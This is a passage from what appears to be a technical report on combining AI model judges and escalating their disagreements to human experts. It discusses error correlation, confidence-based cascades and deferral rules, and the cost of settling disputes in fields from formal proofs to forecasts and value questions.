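The question format also strongly affects how often every model fails. Chen gave a range of models graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one of the 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. Without them, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions. When 52 models choose among four options, at least one is almost certain to guess right, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer. An operator whose models write free-form answers should therefore expect them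 all to be wrong more often than multiple-choice benchmarks suggest. The rate at which they give the same wrong answer might rise less, because free-form answers can be wrong in more ways.

### Whether a different developer helps

Choosing models from different developers, the most common advice for making a committee diverse, has only a small benefit. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models within and across five families, using 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true, rather than the models' written answers. Pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

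The probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, so about half of the shared errors in this comparison would have occurred by chance even if errors were independent. Lower correlation reduces only the rest. Here it lowers the rate of shared errors by about one percentage point, while that rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs. The same drop in correlation would matter more for models that rarely err, because they share few errors by chance.

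Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. The drop in correlation remained when Gorbett and colleagues left those two models out, but it was no longer statistically significant when they also compared only models of similar size.

Other studies also find small or inconsistent differences between pairs of models from the same developer and pairs from different developers. In Kohli's panel, same-developer pairs had a correlation of 0.44 and other pairs 0.39, but the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different companies. When Chen drew several answers from a single model, the correlation between their errors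 was much higher, at 0.80.

### Hard items, wrong labels and shared rubrics

Some of the measured correlation comes from the test rather than the models. Hard items, like Yi's smudged directory page, can mislead judges that have nothing in common. To estimate this effect, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes, so ambiguity alone lowers the count below ten, but not to two.

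However, items can be hard for models without being hard for people. Hossain and colleagues tried to allow for this by measuring difficulty with their small open models, and the correlation between frontier judges barely changed. This is weak evidence, because the errors of small and frontier models correlated at only 0.07, so the questions small models get wrong are a poor guide to the ones frontier models get wrong.

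Wrong reference labels are a more serious problem for the best models. Suppose judges err independently on about 3% of cases, and 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong. On nearly all the mislabelled cases, every judge answers correctly and is marked wrong. Each judge then appears to be wrong 8% of the time, and the correlation between judges' errors appears to be 0.56. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 have this measured error rate and correlation on RewardBench.

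Hossain and colleagues tested for label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which only moved the correlation from 0.21 to 0.23. But they tested it on small models that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, where a few bad labels make little difference. Still, wrong labels probably don't explain all of the correlation. The same 5% of wrong labels would give the less accurate Gemini models a correlation of about 0.28, not the 0.42 measured, and nearly a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce the 0.60 on the safety dataset. Gorbett and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.28 between models' outputs on simple, carefully checked factual statements, which have almost no label noise.

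A single human vote is an even less reliable reference. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to re-judge contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. On the contests where all three models picked a winner, all three contradicted the user 15.8% of the time. The expected rate would be 3.5% if their disagreements with users were independent. Han and Kim note that a user with unusual taste would produce the same pattern.

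Averaging over many votes removed most of the shared error. When Han and Kim compared whole systems, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion among 23 pairs. They also cite an analysis by the Arena team, which found that when twelve models agreed unanimously, the user agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. This does not mean that the models shared an error 39% of the time.

Some agreement also comes from giving the models the same instructions. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 models. When each judge wrote its own scoring rubric, the correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. Giving them only the same headings to score under restored 62% of the total agreement. This correlation is between scores rather than errors, and independent rubrics may lower it because the judges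 are measuring different things.

One of their examples is still worrying for anyone relying on agreement. All three judges gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China, although the government had banned such businesses in 2021. When the judges first had to recall relevant background knowledge and write their own rubrics, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. A procedure based on disagreement would have sent the pitch to an expert only the second time.

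When Kohli changed the prompt's wording, the order of the labels and the sampling temperature, the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

### Choosing a committee

The first step is to run the candidate models on a few hundred cases from the actual task for which experts have settled the answers. Kohli's effective number of votes stabilised at around 200 items. But a count of shared errors is more useful for a committee than a correlation, because it reflects both the models' accuracy and whether their wrong answers match. An expert should also recheck every case where all the models contradict the reference answer, since these cases will be few and are where a mistaken reference is most likely to show up.

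Accuracy should usually come before diversity. With the RewardBench figures, a frontier model that is wrong 8% of the time could have either of these partners:

| Second model | Expert reviews per 1,000 cases | Shared errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model (8% wrong, correlation 0.56) | 65 | 48 |
| A small open model (34% wrong, correlation 0.07) | 348 | 36 |

The small model's errors are almost unrelated to the frontier model's, but it makes so many that the expert has to read 283 more cases to remove 11 or 12 more errors, or about 25 readings per error. The expert could instead keep the second frontier model and read random cases on which the two frontier models agree, finding an error about every 20 readings. Using the small model is therefore worse than using the second frontier model with some random checking, even before counting the effort of resolving so many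 pointless disputes.

Between models of similar accuracy, the one that shares fewer errors with the others is clearly better, because each shared error it turns into a dispute adds only two reviews. Chen found that mixing different models of matched accuracy beat repeated answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues searched for better panels of five and seven judges by replacing at most two of the most accurate members. The best swaps raised majority-vote accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and increased diversity, because the top-ranked models largely duplicated one another. The replacements individually ranked between 15th and 32nd, so an operator would need labelled cases to find them, and should check that they don't create more disputes than the expert can review.

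When there is no time to measure anything, choosing a model from a different developer is a reasonable tiebreaker. For tasks without a single right answer, it may help more to have each model write its own criteria before it scores, as Song and colleagues did, even though this leads to more reviews. The operator of any committee should recount shared errors whenever a developer replaces one of the models, because a drop in disputes alone doesn't show that the committee has improved.

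## When to escalate: disagreement, confidence and model cascades

Once the hospital has chosen its models, it needs a trigger, a rule that decides which cases go to the pharmacist. The examples so far have used the simplest one, which sends a case whenever the models' answers differ. That trigger can't be adjusted when time is short. At an error correlation of 0.3, the hospital's 10,080 disputes would take 5,040 hours to review, so a hospital with only 2,000 hours needs another way to choose among them. Larger committees make this worse, because one differing answer is enough to send a case to the pharmacist.

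An operator can instead use a graded trigger, such as how closely the votes split, how confident one model is, or how likely a second model is to disagree.

### Close votes

With nine models, the operator might review only the cases that split 5–4 or 6–3. This makes sense if close votes are the most likely to be wrong, which depends on how the models fail. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the results for nine models that vote yes or no. Each model is wrong on 20% of ordinary cases, independently of the others. In one case in ten, all nine rely on the same flawed evidence and are wrong much more often. A checker with a 2% error rate can replace the majority's verdict on about a quarter of the cases.

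| Each model's error rate on flawed evidence | Final errors, no checks | Random checks | Checks on close votes | Best choice of vote splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 9.4% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

In the second row, checking close votes is worse than checking at random. A 5–4 vote is wrong 21% of the time, a 6–3 vote 4% and a unanimous vote 24%, so the checker should start with the unanimous cases. An operator can find this out only by labelling some cases at every vote split, including 9–0.

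The checker must also not be misled by the flaw in the evidence. In the 80% version, if the checker is always wrong when the evidence is flawed, checking every case raises the error rate from 11.6% to 11.8%.

### Stated and measured confidence

Measuring confidence takes less compute than holding a vote because it needs only one model. An operator can ask the model how sure it is, or read off the probability it assigned to its answer. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared the two methods on a task where a model picks the better of two chatbot responses. They scored each method by the chance that a correct judgement has higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-4-turbo, stated confidence scored 0.55 and the assigned probability 0.64. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the scores were 0.49 and 0.46.

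A third method did better, with 0.72 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.63 for Mistral-7B. It shows the model a few choices by one human annotator before asking for a judgement, repeats this with examples from other annotators, and averages the results. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree, so the method measures disagreement within a single model. It will miss any error that the model repeats across all of them.

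These models are old, but stated confidence also did worst in a 2026 comparison of triggers for content moderation, described below.

### A cascade, step by step

A *cascade* uses a trigger at each of several stages. A cheap model first answers every case. If its confidence is above a threshold, the cascade returns the answer. If not, a stronger model answers the case, and the cascade compares that model's confidence with a second threshold. A human decides the cases in which neither model's confidence is above its threshold.

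Computer vision used cascades long before language models did. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *FrugalGPT* (2023) applied the idea to language models priced per query and matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), FrugalGPT learns one fixed list of models to try in order and stops when a scoring function rates an answer as good enough. It was designed to save computing costs and did not escalate to a human.

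The alternative to a cascade is routing, which picks one model for each question before any model has answered. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) combines the two in a method that chooses the best next model after each step, so it can skip stages or change their order. In the hospital, a similar system could send a prescription for a new drug straight to the pharmacist.

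However, routing from the question alone seems hard. Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. A perfect router would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but the best router captured only 9% of that gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5-mini, used as a router, chose the same model for every question. This is a reason to let at least one model answer before deciding who else should review the question.

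### The deferral rule

Passing a case up is worthwhile if the next stage is sufficiently more likely to get it right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule for two stages is to pass a case up when

P(next stage is right) − P(current stage is right) > c.

Both probabilities are for the individual case, and c is the cost of escalating it, measured in errors. If c is 0.05, the operator would pay for 20 escalations to avoid one error.

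A confidence threshold uses only the current stage's chance of being right. It ranks cases correctly if the next stage is equally accurate on all of them, but human experts rarely are. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on one question and a 70% chance on another, while the expert has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. A confidence threshold escalates the first question before the second, even though the expert adds 5 percentage points on the first and 29 on the second.

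Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three such failures with image classifiers:

- **The next stage is a specialist.** They paired a general classifier with a stronger one trained on every dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. Confidence sent up difficult pictures of other things, which the dog specialist classified even less accurately.
- **Some labels are random.** Neither model can do better than chance on these cases, but the first model's confidence is low, so the cascade wastes its budget on them.
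- **The mix of cases changes.** They trained both models on data with few examples of some classes, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, which the smaller model's confidence did not reflect.

In all three settings, a small network trained to predict where the second model would correct the first did better than confidence. But it needs labelled cases, and in one variant it overfitted its training data and failed on new pictures. The network had little or no advantage over confidence when the second model was consistently accurate.

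A correction also has to matter to the final decision. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this using about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The goal was to predict the reviewers' average score for each paper. A language model rated the paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and rigour, and a selection rule chose a few of them for humans to judge. Choosing the aspects on which the model and humans were expected to disagree most did worse than choosing those that would most improve the prediction. With the better rules and a GPT model, two or three human ratings predicted the score as well as all ten. A language model extracted the human ratings from existing reviews, so the study simulated selective review rather than trialling it.

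### Predicting disagreement

If running the stronger model is expensive, an operator can train a predictor to estimate when it would disagree with the weaker one. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) does this without using correct answers. For each training question, the researchers drew several answers from a weak and a strong model, then measured how often the strong model's answers differed from a given weak answer and how often they differed from each other. They trained two small predictors to estimate these rates from the weak model's internal activations. The trigger for escalation, which they call *corrected disagreement*, is the first rate minus the second.

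The subtraction matters when a question has no clear answer. Suppose the strong model spreads its answers evenly over five options, one of which is the weak model's choice. The two models disagree 80% of the time, but two answers from the strong model also differ 80% of the time, so the score is zero and the weak model's answer is kept. If the strong model always gives the same answer, and that answer differs from the weak model's, the score is 1.

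The table shows accuracy when the cascade passes 20% of questions to the strong model and draws only one answer from the weak model:

| Trigger | Mathematics | Database queries | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (weak model only) | 38.0% | 49.9% | 44.7% |
| Uncertainty in the weak model's word choices | 46.8% | 56.2% | 50.4% |
| Predictor trained on correct answers | 46.0% | 60.1% | 50.1% |
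| Predicted disagreement | 46.4% | 60.5% | 51.8% |
| Corrected disagreement | 51.3% | 60.8% | 51.9% |
| Perfect knowledge of the gain | 57.8% | 69.8% | 64.6% |

Corrected disagreement was the best of the practical triggers for escalation, although the correction added almost nothing outside mathematics. Corrected disagreement even beat a predictor trained on correct answers, because that predictor estimates only whether the weak model is wrong, not whether the strong model would be right.

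The correction mattered far more in a simulated online shop, where an agent must find and buy a product. When the strong model took over about 20% of the actions, the agent completed 21% of tasks with corrected disagreement, 16% with random selection and 6.5% with uncorrected disagreement. Shopping tasks allow many valid next steps, so two models can differ without either being wrong. In a second environment, where the strong model itself struggled, the correction made no significant difference.

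The method treats the strong model's answers as a proxy for the truth, so it cannot detect errors that both models share. If the cascade ended with a human expert, the equivalent method would predict how often experts disagree with the model and subtract how often they disagree with each other, but training that predictor would take many expert labels.

### Cases that divide people

For some tasks, the operator may want human reviewers to see specifically the cases on which people disagree. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested triggers for escalating such cases on 1,000 items from a collection of possible hate speech that several people had rated. Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, each prompted to emphasise harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law, voted to keep or remove each item and gave reasons.

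A rule that sent an item to a person whenever fewer than four of the five copies agreed would have sent 762 of the 1,000 items. Wawer and Chudziak therefore also measured how similar the copies' reasons were. People disagreed most about the 127 items on which the copies gave similar reasons but different verdicts.

Each trigger's score is the chance that it ranked an item from the quarter that most divided people above an item from the rest. Stated confidence scored 0.61, agreement among ten answers from a single copy 0.64, and the vote split 0.66. Combining votes with the similarity of reasons scored 0.72, almost as much as a classifier trained on human disagreement (0.73). When all five copies had the same prompt, the combined trigger no longer outperformed one that used only the similarity of reasons.

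These scores measure how well a trigger finds contested items, not wrong verdicts. People may disagree about a post because their values differ, because the surrounding conversation is missing, or because one of them was careless. When their values differ, a single expert's decision would only add another opinion.

### Deciding whether two texts disagree

A program can compare yes-or-no answers directly, but free-form answers need a test of equivalence. Noorani and colleagues compared the final answers to mathematics problems, ran pairs of database queries to see whether they returned the same results, and ran pairs of programs on the same tests. For agents, they checked whether two actions would have the same effect. Where no such test exists, a language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which is easier than judging whether either is correct.

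Each test can find a disagreement where there is none or miss a real one. Exact matching treats "0.5" and "1/2" as a dispute. Two database queries can return the same results on one database and different results on another, and two programs can pass the same tests but differ on an untested input. A language model may overlook a difference in dose between two otherwise similar treatment plans.

Suppose the hospital's models write their answers in prose, and the comparison mistakes 5% of disagreements for agreement and 5% of agreements for disagreement. It would miss 504 of the 10,080 real disputes, about 127 of which contain an error by the stronger model. It would also flag 4,496 prescriptions on which the models agree, raising the workload by almost 40%. These extra reviews would have some value, because they are in effect a random sample of agreed cases, and a pharmacist who read them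 properly would find about 123 shared errors.

Comparing answers gets less reliable as the answers get longer. On mathematics, Noorani and colleagues found that agreement among several answers from the weak model was almost as good a trigger as corrected disagreement. On programming, where a language model had to group equivalent programs, agreement was clearly worse than corrected disagreement, and using 16 answers instead of 4 did not help.

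### What a guarantee covers

Operators usually set thresholds by trial and error, but Jung and colleagues found a way to set them with a statistical guarantee. The operator chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with humans, and collects a calibration set of cases that humans have already judged. A program starts with a very high confidence threshold and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement with humans among the cases above it. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds 15%. With the settings in the paper, the accepted judgements meet the target for at least 90% of possible calibration sets.

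In 1,000 trials on Chatbot Arena contests, with 500 calibration cases per trial, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the 85% target 91% of the time. It judged 63% of the contests and left the rest for humans. Using GPT-4's confidence without calibrating it, and accepting any judgment above 85%, met the target in only 0.1% of trials. Choosing the lowest threshold that reached 85% on the calibration set, with no safety margin, met the target about half the time.

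Unlike a disagreement rate, this guarantee counts shared errors, because humans have labelled the calibration cases whether or not the models agree. But it has important limits:

- The calibration cases must be a random draw from the same source as the new ones. The guarantee survived a test in which the responses came from different chatbots, but this is a mild change compared with, say, a new class of drugs.
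- It promises agreement with human judgement, which is only as good as the humans. On Chatbot Arena, this meant a single vote per contest.
- It covers the average accepted case. The models could still be wrong about every patient with a rare condition.
- Low error rates need many labels. To guarantee an error rate below 1% with 90% confidence, the operator needs at least 230 accepted calibration cases without a single mistake, and below 0.1% about 2,300.

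The cases the cascade left for humans were also harder for them to judge. In a test with a 90% target, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on contests the cascade judged, compared with 82% on those it declined.

### Errors add up across stages

Suppose a three-stage cascade handles 100,000 cases:

| Stage | Cases decided | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 70,000 | 1% | 700 |
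| Stronger model | 25,000 | 2% | 500 |
| Human | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.45% | 1,450 |

The humans have the highest error rate because they get the hardest cases, but only 250 of the 1,450 errors were in cases they reviewed. The other 1,200 were in model answers accepted without human review. Perfect human review of the escalated cases would remove 250 errors, while halving the cheap model's error rate on the cases it accepts would remove 350.

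The operator has to measure each stage's error rate on the cases that stage decides. A stronger model that is wrong on 2% of all cases will probably be wrong more often on the cases the weaker model escalates, because the two models' errors are correlated.

### Setting thresholds for a fixed number of hours

If the number of expert hours is fixed, the operator should rank cases by how many errors an hour of review would remove. To estimate this, experts can label and time a recent sample that includes cases from every level of confidence and agreement. Suppose the sample suggests the following about 10,000 disputed cases, and the experts have 2,000 hours:

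| Model's confidence | Cases | Model wrong | Expert wrong | Minutes per review | Errors removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 45% | 35% | 60 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 35% | 5% | 30 | 0.6 |
| High | 6,000 | 25% | 5% | 15 | 0.8 |

If experts started with the least confident cases, they would spend all 2,000 hours on the first row and remove 200 errors. Starting with the last row, they would remove 1,200 errors in 1,500 hours, then another 300 by spending the remaining 500 hours on half of the middle row. If some errors do more damage than others, the operator can weight each error by its harm before ranking.

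The operator should also keep some hours in reserve. Suppose the hospital handles 5,000 prescriptions a day and sends 5% of them, or 250, to pharmacists, who can review 275 a day. If a new drug or a model update raises the share to 8%, or 400 a day, the backlog grows by 125 a day and reaches 1,250 after ten days. Even if the share then returns to 5%, the pharmacists can clear only 25 backlogged cases a day and need 50 days to finish.

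Noorani and colleagues mention the option of a system that continuously adjusts its threshold to stay within budget. Here, it would avoid the backlog by letting 125 more prescriptions a day go out unreviewed. If a quarter of those contained an error, that would be about 31 extra errors a day, just when the models have become less reliable. The pharmacists' workload would look normal throughout, so the hospital should track how many cases would have crossed the old threshold. It should also decide in advance which prescriptions can wait for a pharmacist and which can go out with the stronger model's answer.

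## What it costs to settle a disagreement in different domains

In the hospital examples, settling a disputed prescription took between 15 and 60 minutes of an expert's time. The range across fields is far wider. If two models disagree on 1,000 long multiplications, a computer can redo them all in under a second, while ten disputes in organic chemistry could occupy a chemist for days. An operator can therefore infer little from the number of disputes without estimating how long each will take to settle.

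That price, the *settlement cost*, depends on four quantities:

- the expert time an average dispute takes, including time on disputes the experts give up on
- the delay before anyone knows the answer
- the chance that the verdict is right
- the share of disputes that nobody can settle

The expert time needed to settle a disagreement can be very different from the delay before it is settled. Checking whether a forecast came true may take a minute, but only after a year of waiting. Spending more expert time, for instance on a second opinion, can also make the verdict more reliable.

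Operators tend to overlook the chance that the verdict is right, because they have nothing better to compare it with. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out what happens when they treat fallible verdicts as the truth. If a model is right on a share θ of cases, and experts accept right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability α, the experts will accept a share

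r = sθ + α(1 − θ).

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and the experts accept 90% of right answers (s) and 20% of wrong ones (α). They will accept 86.5% of its answers (r), so the model's error rate will look like 13.5% instead of 5%. An operator who knows s and α can calculate the true accuracy as (r − α)/(s − α), but can't tell which verdicts were wrong. Measuring s and α requires cases with known answers, which are rarest in the fields where experts err most.

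### Formal proofs

Mathematical disputes can take very little expert time to settle if the models write their proofs in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks every step, so no mathematician has to read the proof. If one model asserts a theorem and another denies it, a formal proof from either one settles the dispute. If both models produce proofs that pass, they have almost certainly proved different statements, because the only other explanation is a bug in the checker.

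Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. The statement compiles, but it is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

An expert can spot that mistake at a glance, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom Math produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, an expert would need 56 hours to read them. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the catalogue's exceptional cases. The author's best evidence that the statement is correct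 is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against mistakes that make a theorem false, as in the Fermat example, but not against mistakes that make it weaker and therefore easier to prove.

A computer checked that OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory was valid, but leading specialists needed weeks to determine what it proved. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and five outside experts examined the proof in the autumn of 2026. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were still comparing its definitions with the standard ones. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which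 the proof passed.

Sometimes the theorem formalized in Lean is not meant to be the paper's main theorem. Xena counts 290 papers with Lean code in a collection that OpenAI released in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. An operator who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main theorem had been checked would have been wrong for about 13% of these papers.

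Still, experts spend time on each statement rather than each proof. Once they have approved a set of definitions, they can settle later disputes about the same objects with little work. Proofs in ordinary prose don't have this advantage. For the First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), five AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems, and about 30 expert referees spent up to a week grading at most 50 proofs.

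### Long computations

Disputes about long computations can take little work to settle, even for someone who lacks the computing power to run the computation. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes how a client can give the same job to several servers and be sure of getting the correct answer if at least one is honest.

Suppose two servers run the same program for a million steps and report different results. Each can send a short fingerprint of its memory contents after any step. A referee asks both for the fingerprint after step 500,000. If the fingerprints match, the servers diverged in the second half of the run; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee then repeats the comparison at the middle of that half.

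If the servers first diverge at step 600,000, the disputed range narrows to steps 500,001–1,000,000, then 500,001–750,000, then 500,001–625,000. After ten rounds, fewer than 1,000 steps remain. After 20 rounds, one remains, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The servers agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it, so the referee runs the single step and rejects any server that got it wrong. A program with a trillion steps would need 40 rounds.

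The referee can use fewer rounds by comparing several points in each. *BitVMX* (2024) notes that splitting the disputed stretch into n parts every round covers nˡ steps in l rounds. A hundred-way split would handle the million steps in three rounds, though the servers would have to send more fingerprints in each round.

A server is "honest" here if it ran the program correctly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that if no server did, the procedure still exposes all but one, and the referee accepts the remaining server's wrong answer. If the servers all make the same error, they don't disagree and the procedure never starts. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) rejects the assumption of one honest party as too strong for a network in which everyone is self-interested. The assumption is also strong for two AI models, which can both be wrong without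 any intent to deceive.

The servers must also be able to reproduce each other's results exactly. Arun and colleagues adapted the procedure to the training of neural networks, where the referee narrows a dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the sum depend on the order, so two honest servers can disagree. Forcing all hardware to use the same order fixed this but made a billion-parameter language model about 60% slower to train or run.

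Halving works because every step has one correct result that the referee can calculate. Few arguments in prose break into steps like that, which is a problem for methods that have models argue before a human judge.

### Software and factual look-up

In software, disagreements about what a program does take little effort to settle. Suppose two models write different versions of a billing function. A program can search for an input on which the two versions give different results, such as an amount that one rounds up and the other rounds down. A developer then only has to say which result is right. If the specification doesn't cover that case, neither model was wrong, and the product's owner has to choose.

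Besides passing tests, a change has to satisfy maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, who also care whether it is readable, fits the existing design and will be easy to modify. A maintainer might accept only one of two changes that pass every test. Settling a disagreement over which to accept means reading both, and the consequences of choosing badly may take months to appear.

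*VeriMath* (2026) found a similar gap between automatic checks and expert judgement in AI-written exam questions for mathematics courses. The automatic verifier accepted 94% of the questions, but mathematics educators passed only about 56%. The educators found most questions correct and relevant to the curriculum, but many were unclear or at the wrong level. If code review is at all similar, an operator who budgets only for running the tests will badly underestimate the cost of settling software disputes.

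Disputes about recorded facts, such as a country's unemployment rate in a particular month, should usually take minutes to settle. They take longer when the models have answered different questions. For example, one model may describe a different person with the same name, or use figures from before a revision when the other uses the revised ones. Looking up the answers will confirm both, so someone has to decide what the question meant.

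Careful wording seems to prevent most ambiguity. In *MisleadQA* (2026), two people independently checked each of 150 questions that were ready for release, and both passed 149. But a sample of real disputes between models would contain far more ambiguous questions.

### Graduate-level science

The hardest science tests provide some evidence of how often experts get answers wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Reviewers did not have to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check. In a later audit, experts worked through a sample of 300 questions, and the question writers could reply to objections. Based on this audit, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the answers.

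The selection process probably raised this figure. Contributors could submit only questions that leading models had failed, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong whenever the official answer is wrong. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, out of more than 70,000 attempts. If just 3% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and the models failed them all, those 2,100 bad questions would make up 16% of the ones that passed. Disagreement-based review can concentrate badly worded questions in the same way.

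One expert's objection is not a reliable verdict either. On a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, Phan and colleagues found a disagreement rate of about 18% after several reviewers and the question's author had given their views. Counting every question to which a single reviewer objected would have raised the rate to 25%. The fuller procedure therefore overturned about 28% of the objections, sometimes because another reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some of the overturned objections may still have been right, since authors have a reason to defend their own questions.

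In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole test. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689, or 28%. Many of the corrections fixed the reference solution or the notation rather than the answer, so these counts do not imply that most answers were wrong.

Zhai and colleagues don't report how many hours each question took, but their procedure must have used a lot of expert time. For each corrected question, outside experts screened the original, internal experts reviewed their findings, two independent teams proposed repairs, and internal experts chose or combined them. If each of those five steps took one person an hour, a corrected question took five expert hours, 60 times the five minutes that the original reviewers had.

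The share of disputes that experts could not settle varied widely by field. Among the questions that failed the first round of checks, the experts judged 36.8% of the mathematics answers wrong and left under 4% undecided. The figures for biology and medicine were nearly the same. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the experts left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers undecided. This variation partly reflects which experts were available, because Zhai and colleagues set aside questions that needed expertise they lacked and attempted repairs only in five scientific fields. Physics was one of the five, and most of its disputed answers can probably be shown to be right or wrong.

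Models were often right when they contradicted the official answer. On questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. However, the experts saw several models' answers while they worked and may have favoured those answers.

For GPQA Diamond, another widely used set of graduate-level science questions, *Humanity's Last Hallucination* estimates that at least 26% of the questions are defective. This figure deserves less weight because the audit is openly polemical and its estimate for Humanity's Last Exam, 33%, is about twice what Phan and colleagues found.

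### Forecasts

Forecasts take little expert time to settle, but nobody can settle them before the event. If two models disagree about whether a drug trial will succeed, an expert can offer a third opinion now, or the operator can wait two years for the result. By then, the hospital or investor who asked has usually acted, so the result is useful only as a label for training or evaluating models.

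A single outcome is also weak evidence of which forecast was better. Suppose one model gives each of a series of unrelated events a 70% chance, another gives each 60%, and the true chance is 70%. It would take about 140 outcomes, on average, for the evidence to favour the first model by 20 to 1. If the forecasts were 90% and 50%, and the true chance were 90%, about eight would be enough. Small disagreements between forecasters are therefore almost impossible to settle case by case, however clear the outcomes are.

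### Questions of value

Some disagreements can't be settled by facts. Suppose two models disagree about whether a hospital should fund an expensive drug that extends life by three months. They may differ on how much longer patients live, how severe the side effects are, or what else the money could buy, all of which experts can investigate. But if the models still disagree afterwards about how to weigh three months for one patient against better care for many others, more research won't settle it.

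The hospital still needs an answer, so a person or committee with the authority to decide must provide it. That decision can't be measured for accuracy, but the hospital can check whether the committee followed a fair procedure and would treat similar cases alike. Asking an expert about each case separately is also wasteful, because the committee can write a policy once and the models can then apply it to thousands of requests, leaving people to handle disputes about what the policy means.

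The operator should therefore find out what kind of dispute it is before sending it to an expert. A specialist in the drug has no special authority to decide how the hospital should spend its money, but their verdict, once recorded as a label, would look just like a finding of fact.

### Spending a fixed budget across fields

The entries in this table are rough judgements, apart from the figures for science.

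| Field | Expert time | Delay | Reliability of the verdict | Disputes left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long computation | Almost none | Minutes to hours | Certain if one party is honest | None if results are reproducible |
| Formal proof | None for the proof, minutes to weeks for a new statement | The same | Very high for the proof, lower for its meaning | Those where neither side has a proof |
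| Software | Minutes for behaviour, hours for quality | Up to months for quality | High for behaviour | Those the specification doesn't cover |
| Factual look-up | Minutes | Minutes | High | Ambiguous questions |
| Graduate-level science | Probably hours, from several experts | Days to weeks | About 72% of single objections upheld | From under 4% to about 75%, depending on the field |
| Forecast | Minutes | Until the event | High for the outcome, low for which forecast was better | Most small differences |
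| Question of value | Hours per policy | Days to months | No fact to compare it with | All, until someone with authority decides |

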